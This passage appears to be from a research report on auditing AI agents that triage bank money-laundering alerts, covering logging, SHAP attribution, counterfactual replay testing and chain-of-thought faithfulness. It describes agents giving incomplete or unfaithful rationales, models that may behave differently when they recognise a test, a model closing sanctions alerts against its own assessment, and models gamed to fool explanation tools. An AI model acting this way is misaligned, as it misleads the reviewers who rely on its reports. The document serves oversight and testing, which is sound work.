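| Versions and settings | Model, prompt, random seeds, stored tool results | Whether the bank can rerun the alert |

The recorded inputs should be the text the model actually received, or a fault like the shortened prompts will go unnoticed. The log should also record when a component did nothing. The cryptocurrency pipeline stored the gate's result only when the gate fired, so for some cases the researchers could give only a range for each component's responsibility.

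The bank should also record who set the rule's threshold and who approved the model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes logging approvals, waivers and version changes alongside technical events. If the override decides most cases, the person who chose its threshold may have more influence over them than anyone who reviews an alert.

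### What happened and why

A complete log lets a bank reconstruct what happened, but not necessarily why. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the order of events does not establish that one caused another. *LEDGER* (2026), a system for auditing agents, keeps captured records separate from any structure that software later infers from them. A bank could similarly record that the model received a score, and mark the claim that the model followed it as a conclusion that needs testing.

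Guda and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their system can confirm from the case number alone that a record is complete and that the agents followed its controls. The record includes the factors behind the decision, but the proof doesn't show that those factors determined the decision. A record could still pass if a model copied a score and logged "cash deposits" as its reason.

Mahale therefore distinguishes a record that lets someone put the steps in order from one that lets them replay a step with a change. Replay is difficult because a model can respond differently to the same prompt even when its randomness setting is zero. In an experiment Mahale cites, 1,000 runs of one prompt at that setting produced 80 different responses because the server's load affected the calculations. A bank that runs its own model can control this effect, but one that uses a vendor's model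 would have to allow for the variation in every test.

For the café owner's alert, the bank could establish from the log that the rule and the model both received the score and both indicated escalation. It could then state in the file that the rule was sufficient to escalate the alert. Before stating that the deposits were sufficient, it would have to rerun the model without the score, using evidence from an agent that hadn't been given the score either.

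## Feature-attribution explanations compared with written rationales

A fixed monitoring rule needs no separate explanation, because an analyst can see which threshold the deposits crossed. The café owner's score of 0.86 came from an upstream machine-learning model, which may combine hundreds of variables, or features. Banks usually explain such a score numerically, using feature attribution to split it into a contribution from each feature. Software calculates these contributions from the model's own outputs, so they are linked to the decision in a way that a language model's rationale is not. They can still mislead, and analysts often find them hard to use.

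### Splitting a score between two features

The usual method is the Shapley value, which also divided the credit among the parts of the cryptocurrency pipeline. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among the players of a game. In a monitoring model, the players are the features. For a model with *n* features, the contribution of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

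The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's score given only those features. The fraction again gives every order equal weight.

Take a model with two features, cash deposits and a new account.

| What the model knows | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.10 |
| Cash deposits alone | 0.30 |
| New account alone | 0.20 |
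| Both | 0.60 |

The model can learn about the deposits before or after the account, so each order has a weight of ½:

φ(cash) = ½ [(0.30 − 0.10) + (0.60 − 0.20)] = 0.30

φ(new account) = ½ [(0.20 − 0.10) + (0.60 − 0.30)] = 0.20

The contributions add up to 0.50, which is the rise from 0.10 to 0.60. On their own, the deposits would add 0.20 and the new account would add 0.10. The other 0.20 appears only when the two occur together, and the formula splits it equally between them. A reviewer who saw only "+0.30" and "+0.20" would not know that 0.20 of the rise came from the combination.

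### What a reviewer sees

SHAP is a family of methods that apply this formula to machine-learning models. Calculating it directly for hundreds of features would take far too long, but TreeSHAP, a version for models made of decision trees, computes exact values quickly. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) describes it as close to a default choice for explaining tree-based fraud models.

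LIME, the other common method, makes many altered copies of a case, has the model score them, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights are the explanation. These weights don't necessarily add up to the original model's score, and they can change between runs because LIME alters the copies at random. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) notes concerns about this instability.

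The money-mule model at OCBC has 280 features, and the bank keeps the ten largest SHAP contributions for each alert. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* gives this example entry: "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum: SHAP = +0.34". The feature compares money received over the past week with money received over the past 180 days. The contribution is in log-odds, so +0.34 multiplies the odds that the customer is a mule by about 1.4, before a final adjustment to the score. An analyst could easily misread it as a rise of 34 percentage points in the probability.

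Some feature-attribution displays are easier to read. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), a study of online payment fraud, analysts saw the six features that contributed most to the risk score, each with a plain description. Features that raised the score appeared in red, and those that lowered it appeared in green.

### What the numbers guarantee

A bank that keeps the model, data and settings, and fixes any random choices, can recompute an old attribution and get the same numbers. It can also check that SHAP contributions add up to the score. That check can't confirm how the score should be divided, because contributions of 0.45 and 0.05 would also have added up to 0.50 in the example above. The 0.30 and 0.20 follow from Shapley's rule for sharing credit, which is reasonable but not the only possible rule.

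Feature attribution covers every input, including any an analyst might hesitate to write down. Across 400 customers, age influenced OCBC's scores more than any other feature, and older customers tended to get higher scores. A model writing its own rationale might have mentioned only the transactions.

### Where attributions go wrong

To calculate a score "without" the café owner's deposits, the software has to replace them with other values, called a baseline. If the baseline is the average customer's deposits, his cash will look extraordinary and get a large contribution. If it is an average café's, the contribution may be close to zero. Both numbers are correct, but they measure his deposits against different baselines. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that in a linear model, a feature at its average value gets no credit when the baseline is the average.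 *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a test of another attribution method, integrated gradients, in which changing the baseline from zero to the average reversed the sign of most contributions. It argues that this dependence is a fault only if the baseline goes unstated or someone presents the result as the only correct answer.

Related features cause a different problem. OCBC's model measures similar activity over 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. Replacing one of these figures while keeping the others can produce an impossible customer, such as one who received more in a week than in the month containing it. The alternative is to use replacement values that fit the remaining features, but those are hard to estimate. The two approaches can give very different results, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats "the Shapley value" of a feature as undefined until someone states which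 approach was used.

An attribution method can also spread credit for a single burst of activity over several related features, giving each a small share. The 15 most influential features in OCBC's model accounted for only about 46% of the total attribution across those 400 customers. A list of the top ten features can therefore omit much of what affected a score.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can mislead, by giving credit to an irrelevant feature and none to a relevant one. The proof does not establish how often this happens in monitoring models.

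Different methods also give different reasons for the same alert. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, another method for tree models, shared 53% of their top six features. The overlap was 41% between SHAP and LIME, and 23.5% between LIME and TreeInterpreter. On another fraud dataset, *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) compared two SHAP algorithms on the same model. Their feature rankings had a correlation of only 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

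For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into conflicts between explanation methods. In a separate survey, 86% of responses showed people either relying on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or not knowing what to do. A bank that always uses one method won't see these conflicts, but the method may still be wrong.

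Someone can also build a model so that its attributions mislead. LIME and some versions of SHAP work by running the model on artificial cases. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that detected those cases. The classifiers discriminated by race on real people but gave harmless answers on the artificial cases, so the explanations hid the discrimination. A bank has little reason to build such a model for its own use, but it should be careful about attributions for a vendor's model that it can't inspect.

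Finally, an accurate attribution may be useless to an investigator. In a study of cryptocurrency laundering, *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), SHAP ranked a transaction's value, year and day of the week among the dominant features. An investigator would want to know whether one account had spread money across many others, and separate feature contributions don't show that pattern. The choice of features is partly to blame, since a bank can add features that count counterparties, as OCBC does.

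### Tests with fraud analysts

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested whether attributions help people make decisions. Three professional analysts reviewed 500 real online purchases under each of seven conditions. A fraud model had scored the purchases as uncertain, and the analysts could approve, decline or escalate each one. Two conditions used fake explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in a purchase's timestamp.

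| What the analysts saw | Estimated revenue lost to wrong decisions | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 |

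The score alone made analysts much faster. Adding a real explanation slowed them down again without improving their decisions, and fake explanations did about as well as real ones. Yet analysts felt surer with real explanations than with the score alone. They were certain of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, although the difference for SHAP could be chance.

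With only three analysts, the study could have missed a small benefit. The conditions also ran in sequence, with SHAP before the other explanations, so analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. The same analysts had taken part in *How can I choose an explainer?*, where their accuracy was 51% with the score and 57% to 60% with an explanation added. The difference was not statistically significant. That earlier study weighted all mistakes equally, and half of its purchases were fraudulent, compared with the real rate of 15% in the later study.

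In interviews, the analysts said the explanations helped them find parts of the data to focus on, but they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions. SHAP can therefore be useful to someone validating the model but of little help to the person reviewing an alert.

### Attributions and rationales side by side

A written rationale has nearly the opposite strengths.

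| | Feature attribution | Language model's rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the computation | Software calculates it from the model's outputs | The model writes it as new text and may omit what changed the decision |
| Repeatability | Same result with the same model, data, settings and random choices | Another run may give other reasons |
| Evidence in text | Only what the bank has turned into features | Can discuss receipts, emails and an analyst's comments |
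| Readability | Poor without training | Good |
| Errors a reader may miss | An unsuitable baseline, or credit split among related features | A false or incomplete reason in fluent prose |

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, compared the two kinds of explanation in four small open-weight language models that predicted bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licences from tables of figures. They asked each model whether a given feature would have a positive, negative or neutral effect, and compared its answer with the direction of the effect that SHAP measured in its predictions.

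Averaged over the three tasks, the models' answers matched SHAP for 25% to 57% of features, depending on the model and the prompt. Guessing would match about 33%. Asking the models to justify their answers improved agreement by a few percentage points on average. The researchers suspect that the models based their answers on the names of features, such as "cash" or "profit", rather than on how they used those features. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) also found that language models' explanations of loan predictions often conflicted with SHAP.

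The three-task study is limited evidence about case notes because its models answered a general question about each feature without seeing a case, whereas an agent explains a particular decision. The models also predicted poorly, and the SHAP values were estimated from a small number of random orders. Still, the result suggests that a bank shouldn't treat a language model's account of which features it relies on as a measurement.

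### When a language model narrates the numbers

Banks can combine feature attributions with written rationales by having a language model put the attributions into words. OCBC first showed its analysts SHAP charts, which they found slow to interpret. They reported that the language model's narratives took less effort. The analysts also confirmed 89% of the alerts they reviewed, up from 61% under the old system, but OCBC had replaced its fixed rules with a machine-learning model, so the increase is not evidence that the narratives helped.

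A bank can check a narrative more easily than an ordinary rationale, because it already has the numbers that the narrative should match. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts the importance rank, contribution sign and value of each feature mentioned in the narrative. The system compares these with the SHAP table and sends any mismatch back for correction. A narrative that passes is faithful to the table, including any errors in it.

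Narrators mostly copy feature values correctly but have more trouble with signs. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found that every model tested stated at least 90% of feature values correctly on every dataset. On a set of German loan applications, however, the models often got the sign wrong when a feature sounded bad but had helped the applicant, such as having no checking account or a credit history labelled "critical". These two features and one about savings accounted for 43% of the sign errors. The narrators had relied on common sense instead of what the scoring model did, which makes the text more plausible but less faithful. Smaller models made more of these mistakes.

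OCBC had evaluators score narratives from three models on 20 confirmed mule alerts. For factual accuracy, GPT-OSS-120B scored 4.20 out of 5, Qwen3-Next 3.65 and Gemma-3-27B 2.55. Common errors included overstating contributions tenfold and misreading the ratio between money in and money out. OCBC chose GPT-OSS-120B and tightened its instructions, and it has people review the narratives periodically.

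A narrative can also add meaning that the numbers lack. One of OCBC's published examples describes a customer who has five accounts and "has been around" for more than 32 years, and suggests an attempt to use established accounts for crime. SHAP values don't measure intent. The 32 years may be the customer's age rather than the age of the accounts, since customer age is the model's most influential feature. If the narrator did misread age as time with the bank, the text would still pass a check of rank, sign and value. The analyst confirmed that alert, so the outcome would not have exposed the mistake.

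Readers may like narratives more than they benefit from them. In *NEURON* (2026), a clinical test, narratives covered 94% of the total SHAP contribution and scored 0.81 for meeting readers' needs, compared with 0.56 for the raw numbers. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested narratives on five tasks about forecasts of household electricity use, with language models standing in for human readers. The narratives did not improve accuracy on any task. When estimating how far off a forecast was, the language models were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the forecasting model's error statistics, and 39.2% when they also had a narrative.

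Lukassen and colleagues also report that narratives raised confidence, which they traced in a control experiment to the presence of text, whatever its content. The narratives seemed to make readers worse at spotting forecasts based on abnormal data. Human analysts might react differently, but the pattern resembles that in the fraud experiment, where explanations raised confidence without improving decisions.

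### Why word-level attribution doesn't carry over to agents

A bank could in principle apply the Shapley formula to the words in an alert file and measure how much each contributed to the agent's decision. This is reasonable when a model reads a fixed text and returns a single prediction. *Shapley in Context* (2026) argues that Shapley values with a fixed baseline reliably explain such predictions on financial text. But *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) points out that the usual guarantees for Shapley values assume a model that always gives the same output for the same input, and language models often don't.

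Deleting a word to test an agent has the same drawback as replaying an early step, because any change in the records the agent later retrieves would count as the word's influence. The number of model calls is also a problem. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues needed about 440 to explain one case with 21 features. An alert file can contain thousands of words, and each test would require a complete run of the agent.

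In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried SHAP on an agent that handled airline bookings. They reduced each run to six yes-or-no marks, such as whether the agent had kept track of the facts consistently. They then trained a small model to predict success from those marks and applied SHAP to that model, so the result explained the small model rather than the agent. It showed which marks generally went with failure, but not what had gone wrong in a particular run.

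Attribution is more practical for larger units than for words. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides a run into parts such as tool calls, their results and memories, and Shah offers a Shapley version of step-by-step replay. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) assigns credit to tools. It runs the agent with different sets of tools and measures how similar each answer is to the original, which takes about 130 runs for eight tools. In tests on simple requests, removing the most important tool lowered similarity by 0.67, compared with 0.05 for the least important. The method doesn't account for the order in which the agent used the tools or separately measure interactions between them.

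Similarity is also a poor measure for alerts, because two notes about the café could match almost word for word while one ends in "close" and the other in "escalate". A bank using this method should measure changes in the disposition instead.

### Asking for a score instead of a story

A bank can also have a language model return a score and write no rationale. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *JevRisk*, built a system of this kind for rating customers' money-laundering risk. Ordinary code checks the customer's transactions for eight red flags based on Canadian guidance, such as unusually frequent cash deposits. A language model called Jev then reads the flags, the customer's profile and a summary of the activity, and answers two fixed yes-or-no questions with probabilities. One asks whether the customer's occupation is high risk in itself, and the other whether the customer is. The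 score is their product:

*r* = *p*(occupation) · *p*(customer)

On synthetic data from Scotiabank, the system ranked a high-risk customer above a lower-risk one 92.3% of the time, compared with 83.0% for counting red flags. It did about as well as the best conventional model trained on 1,000 labelled customers, but models trained on several thousand did better. The "high risk" label came from the bank's own rating, not from proven laundering.

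This design removes the risk of an unfaithful rationale and separates the occupation from the overall judgement. The bank can trace every red flag to a transaction and a threshold. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Jev's judgement "is not explained", and a reader could easily mistake the flags for its reasons. When the researchers removed the flags and the facts calculated for them, the system still ranked customers correctly 91.1% of the time. The profile and the activity summary apparently contained most of the information Jev needed.

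A score is easier to test than a note because the bank can change one input and see how far the number moves. Rating all 195,789 customers cost about $9, so trying all 256 combinations of the eight red flags for one customer would cost just over a cent. The bank would have to edit the activity summary to match each combination. Otherwise, Jev would receive contradictory input, such as a statement that frequent cash deposits were absent directly below a list of those deposits.

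## Testing whether logged rationales match what drove the decisions

Counterfactual replay means changing one fact in an alert and running the alert again, as in the café owner's case. A weak influence changes only a few dispositions in a hundred, so the bank needs many alerts and simple statistics to distinguish that influence from chance.

Nobody seems to have published such a test on real alerts. The closest work uses synthetic compliance cases, and much of the statistical method comes from studies of hospital decisions.

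### A paired replay test

Suppose the bank wants to know whether earlier closures influence its agent, and whether the agent's notes disclose this. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the factor, and write down in advance what result would count as an influence.
2. Draw 2,000 past alerts at random, each on a different customer with an earlier closure on file. Make a second version of each alert without the closure, and delete any comments that refer to it.
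3. Run a sample of both versions several times with nothing changed, to measure how often the disposition flips by chance.
4. Run both versions of all 2,000 alerts with the agent's normal settings, in random order.
5. Count the flips in each direction.
6. Read the notes on the flipped alerts, and count how many give the factor as a reason.

The results might look like this.

| | Escalated without the earlier closure | Closed without the earlier closure |
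|---|---|---|
| Closed with the earlier closure | 60 | 1,500 |
| Escalated with the earlier closure | 410 | 30 |

The agent closed 78.0% of the alerts when the earlier closure was in the file and 76.5% when it wasn't, a net effect of 1.5 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the 90 flips. If the earlier closure had no influence, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *b* flips in one direction and *c* in the other, the statistic is

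χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about twice in a thousand tests (*p* ≈ 0.002). The 95% confidence interval for the net effect runs from about 0.6 to 2.4 points. If the bank tested ten factors at the usual 5% threshold, it would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one spurious effect. To account for this, it should use a threshold of 0.5%, which this result also meets.

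The bank then reads the notes on the 60 alerts that the agent closed only when the earlier closure was in the file. Arcuschin and colleagues also limited this check to flipped pairs, because a pair with matching decisions gives no evidence of an influence. Suppose six of the 60 notes give the earlier closure as a reason. If chance flips are equally common in both directions, they account for about 30 of the 60, and the earlier closure accounts for the other 30. At least 24 or so of the notes therefore left out something that changed the decision. (The 30 is an estimate, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 49.)

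Nobody can identify the 24 notes, because any of the 54 notes that don't mention the closure might belong to a decision that flipped by chance. The bank therefore has good evidence of a fault in the agent but can't call any particular note unfaithful.

To investigate one alert, the bank would have to run both versions many times. If the agent closed the café owner's alert in 19 of 20 runs with the earlier closure and in 4 of 20 without it, the earlier closure would clearly have a strong influence on the decision. But since the agent sometimes closed the alert without the earlier closure, the bank still couldn't be certain that it had determined the outcome of the run in the case file.

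### Measuring chance flips first

In *Instability Floors* (2026), Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues measured how often a hospital agent's decisions change when the same case is rerun. The agent made six yes-or-no decisions about each of 16 invented patients in ten identical runs. With a model identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, 8.7% of pairs of identical runs gave different decisions. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, for which the agent had no written criteria. A vague policy for bank alerts might cause similar instability. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

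In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) reran 50 synthetic compliance alerts on several older models. Depending on the model, all runs agreed on 68% to 100% of the alerts. But he ran some models three times and others eight, and more runs make full agreement less likely. If an agent returns one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, and eight runs only 43% of the time.

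His later study, *DFAH-Bench* (2026), used newer models on compliance and data-quality cases. About 95% of GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions and 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's matched the most common decision for the case. Each case had three runs and three possible decisions, which implies that two identical runs would differ about 7% to 12% of the time.

Chance flips make the total number of flips a poor guide to whether a factor matters. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the agent closes an alert without the earlier closure in the file, and *p*₁ the probability that it closes the alert with it. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected flip rate between the two versions is

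*d* = ½ (*f*₀ + *f*₁) + (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

where *f* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) is how often two identical runs of one version differ. Suppose *p*₀ is 0.6 and *p*₁ is 0.7. Identical runs then differ 48% of the time without the earlier closure and 42% with it, an average of 45%, and the two versions differ from each other 46% of the time. An influence of ten points has added one point to the flip rate.

If the bank had rerun only the version without the earlier closure, it would have found more flips between identical runs (48%) than between the two versions (46%), and might have concluded that the closure had no influence. The direction of the flips shows the influence much more clearly, because the agent closes the alert only when the closure is present in 28% of pairs, and only when it is absent in 18%.

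Chance flips have no preferred direction, so McNemar's test is valid even without identical runs. The bank needs those runs to interpret the flips and to decide how many pairs to test. For an 80% chance of detecting a net effect δ at the 5% threshold, it needs roughly

*n* ≈ 7.85 · *d* / δ²

pairs. An effect of 1.5 points requires about 1,570 pairs if 4.5% of them flip, but nearly 3,500 if 10% do.

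A small test can easily produce a false discovery if it doesn't measure how often decisions flip when nothing changes. In a pilot with four patients, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that 6 of 24 decisions flipped when they described the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, but 5 of 24 flipped when they changed nothing. They later noticed that one prompt was worded differently in the comparison version, which made some of the results unusable.

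The bank should also test an irrelevant edit, because edits that preserve the meaning can still change a model's output. *Compared to What?* (2026) notes that paired bias tests tacitly attribute any difference to the edited attribute, and it uses harmless paraphrases as a baseline. For the café owner's alert, the bank could replace the line about the earlier closure with an equally long one about a new phone number. Torres and colleagues similarly reorder equivalent transactions and measure how often the decision stays the same.

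Some influences are so large that these precautions hardly matter. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), rerunning a set of triage dilemmas moved the models' choices by an average of 1.1 points, while the tested influences moved them by 15.0.

### Keeping the replays comparable

An agent that reruns an old alert today may retrieve newer transactions, so the bank should freeze the data. Khatchadourian points out that a stored list of tool results isn't enough, because the agent may make a query it didn't make the first time. The test needs a rule for handling those queries, and it must reset any records the agent can change.

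The bank also has to record what its software did. Khatchadourian's logs showed a randomness setting of zero for Claude models, but the requests omitted it. When his software couldn't find a valid decision in a model's answer to a compliance alert, it entered "investigate" without marking it as a default. In a paired test, that substitution could create a false change in the decision or hide a real one.

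Setting the randomness to zero does not reliably prevent chance flips. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that it eliminated them for three of four models on their own computer, but not for a model they reached through an online service. If the bank's live agent uses a higher setting, a test at zero also examines a different agent. At zero, a factor that moves the probability of closing the alert from 49% to 51% changes the decision every time, while one that moves it from 60% to 90% never does.

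Agents can also reach the same decision after different searches. In *DFAH-Bench*, complete sequences of tool calls, including their inputs and results, agreed only 45% to 52% of the time. In one data-quality case, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for earlier fixes three times. One search found nothing, and the other two, worded slightly differently, found an entry about 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. The model escalated the case all three times. In the café test, the agent might also fail to retrieve the earlier closure in some runs, so the bank has to check the tool log to see whether the model received the fact being tested.

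That check works only if the log is complete. Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from each of 48 records, and the repeated runs still agreed perfectly because every record had the same gap. Comparing the records with a separate log from the software that ran the tools exposed all 48 deletions.

### How many notes the bank has to read

A bank can also have people read a random sample of notes for contradictions between the stated facts and the disposition. If a share *r* of all notes contain a contradiction, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For 300 notes, this chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 1%, so a sample with no contradictions is still compatible with about 100 contradictory notes in every 10,000. The bank would need about 3,000 notes with no contradictions to lower this upper limit on *r* to 0.1%. If reviewers notice only half of the contradictions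 they read, the limit for 300 notes doubles to about 2%.

Even a fairly large sample can miss the cases that matter most. In Huyut's sanctions study, one model closed 17 alerts on listed persons against its own assessment, out of 7,383 alerts. A random sample of 300 would have had about an even chance of missing all 17. The automatic check of every note would do better, but neither method replaces the replays.

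### What replays miss

A replay is informative only if the edited alert is realistic. Torres and colleagues reject edits that produce impossible facts, such as negative amounts or inconsistent dates, and limit how much each edit can change.

Changing only the café owner's name leaves other clues to his background in the file, so the test may underestimate the effect of that background. Bellibatlu and colleagues, who used explicit descriptions of patients, warn that a model might ignore an explicit label but respond to names, postcodes or writing style. A single name can also have effects unrelated to the group it suggests. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) used two names for each group to separate these effects from those of the group.

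If an earlier closure makes the agent more likely to close structuring alerts but less likely to close alerts about foreign payments, the flips could cancel out and McNemar's test would not detect the influence. The bank can guard against this by testing each type of alert separately, but it then needs more alerts. A backup reason can also hide an influence unless the bank removes both, as in the earlier tests on the café owner's file.

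The bank can test only the factors it has thought of. An automated search like the one by Arcuschin and colleagues can suggest others, but the list may still be incomplete.

Results also go out of date, since vendors can update a model without changing its name. Bellibatlu and colleagues received 48 different system identifiers over 400 calls to one online model. A bank should repeat the test after any known change and regularly rerun a small fixed set of alerts to detect unannounced changes.

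Finally, a model might recognise a test and behave more carefully than usual. An alert with invented names and a case number beginning "TEST" would be easy to recognise as a test. Copies of real alerts, in their normal format and mixed with current work, would be harder to recognise, but the bank would have to keep the test results out of customers' files.

### Reading the model's internal states

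The bank might need fewer replays if it could see what the model was computing as it wrote its reasoning. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced VERITAS, a method that attempts something like this by translating a model's internal states into the words they make the model more likely to produce. The researchers compared faithful and unfaithful traces for the same questions and identified words more strongly associated with the faithful ones, such as "provided" and "assess". A simple classifier then predicts whether a new trace is faithful from how strongly these words register at each layer and stage of the reasoning.

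Across five datasets, VERITAS averaged a balanced accuracy of 74.9% with one small model and 73.7% with another. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful traces, so guessing scores 50%. The best alternatives reached about 65%. Small language models that judged the text alone averaged about 58% and 50%, which suggests that reading a trace is a poor way to tell whether it is faithful. On biomedical questions, VERITAS scored lower, at 64% and 62%.

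A score of 75% would leave a bank with many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 traces are unfaithful and the method classifies 75% of each kind correctly, it flags 75 unfaithful traces and 225 faithful ones, so three out of four flags are wrong. The method could help reviewers decide which traces to examine first, but it couldn't establish whether a given trace was faithful.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers fed finished traces, many written by other models, into two small open-weight models and read those models' internal states. The method therefore measures how a second model processes the text, which may differ from how the original model produced it. It also needs traces that people have already labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and nobody seems to have labelled any for compliance alerts. Wang, He and colleagues recommend treating the results as diagnostic tools rather than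 the truth about a model's behaviour.

Other internal measures can fail more badly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested a measure of how much a model's answer changes when the model can't see its reasoning. The measure clearly separated two models but ranked the less faithful one higher. A bank should validate any such measure on cases where it already knows what influenced the decision.

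### Training models to disclose influences

Developers can also train a model to report what influenced it. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) did this with hint tests, in which a model answers a question with and without a cue, such as a professor's opinion. A second model reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts what the first would have answered without it. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to disclose the cue's influence. Training then makes reasoning that allows correct predictions more likely and misleading reasoning less likely.

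After training, a monitor reading the reasoning could identify 87% of influenced answers on one set of logic questions, up from 12%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. When Hase and Potts instead told a large Qwen model how they would test its reasoning, or asked it to be exhaustive or faithful, the best prompt scored 25 points below training on a measure that combines detection and false alarms.

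The cue can still influence the answer after this training. In one example, a user described eating her husband's last donut and suggested it wasn't wrong. The trained model wrote that it would normally call the act unacceptable but would adjust its answer to match the user's opinion. A compliance agent with the same training might write that the café deposits warranted escalation but that it was closing the alert because the bank had closed the last one. The decision would be bad, but a reviewer could see why the agent made it.

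The gains were much smaller outside this setting. With more general changes to the questions, the second model's predictions improved by only about two points, and training on cues did not carry over to those changes. The combined score rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that warned against one. The smaller gain for warnings could matter in compliance, where files contain many negative statements, such as "not the person on the list". Training also reduced the models' accuracy, usually by one or two points.

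A bank can't retrain a vendor's closed model in this way, but it could try the method on an open-weight one. Hase and Potts ran a small version in about two and a half hours for roughly $6. The bank would then have to use real alerts to test the agent on factors that weren't in the training. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cautions that improving one measure of faithfulness may not improve others.

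### Agents that audit their own reasoning

Another proposal is for the agent to check its reasoning before it acts. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, had a model write four chains of reasoning in different styles and select two for an audit. The auditor, which uses the same underlying model, looks for faults such as missing assumptions, circular arguments and contradictions. The system repairs only the faulty steps, then repeats the audit for up to ten rounds.

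On a set of questions that required facts from several sources, the share of traces with no detected faults rose from 24.9% with ordinary written reasoning to 81.4% with the full method, which included repairs to the traces. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 38.3% to 43.7%. Without the repairs, only 33.7% of traces had no detected faults, but 44.0% of answers were correct, so the repairs greatly improved the text without improving the answers.

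Yuan and colleagues call reasoning "faithful" when the available evidence supports each step, which a bank would call grounded. They scored the results with the same audit procedure that guided the repairs, so some of the improvement may come from writing to satisfy the auditor. Their experiments used small models on question answering, and they acknowledge that biases in the underlying model may affect the audit.

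This kind of repair could even be harmful in a case note. If the café agent first wrote that it had followed the earlier closure, an auditor would reasonably object, and the agent might cite figures for seasonal takings instead. The revised note would be better supported by evidence but less faithful to how the agent decided. A bank using self-auditing should therefore keep every draft and the auditor's objections, and send the alert to a person if a repair changes the main reason but not the disposition.

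### Relying less on the narrative

A bank can also design the process to rely less on the agent's explanation of its own decisions. OpenAI's *AML Analysis with the Agents SDK on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a programming example published in July, shows one way to do this. In its invented case, a wholesaler deposits $9,200, $9,500 and $9,800 in cash on one day, then wires $28,200 to an overseas supplier.

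The agent can look up the customer and the transactions and run a fixed set of checks, but it can't change anything. It returns its findings in set fields, including the transaction numbers, the number of cash deposits, their total, and the share of the money that left in the wire. Ordinary code calculates the same figures and rejects the assessment if the agent's figures differ. One test changes the deposit total to $50,000 but keeps the genuine transaction numbers, and the code rejects the assessment.

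The agent also has no authority to draft or file a report. A person must approve drafting and give a reason. If the person refuses, the refusal stays on record, and a revised analysis needs a new approval. An examiner can therefore establish which facts the code verified, who approved the next step and what information that person had, without trusting the agent's description of its reasoning.

The code doesn't compare the findings with the recommendation, so an agent could report both warning signs correctly, recommend a routine review and still pass. It also doesn't fully check the free text. OpenAI leaves both checks to a qualified reviewer, but the code requires only 12 characters for the reviewer's reason and would accept "ok, approved". OpenAI describes the example as a learning aid rather than a production system, and the default run uses a prepared assessment without calling a model.

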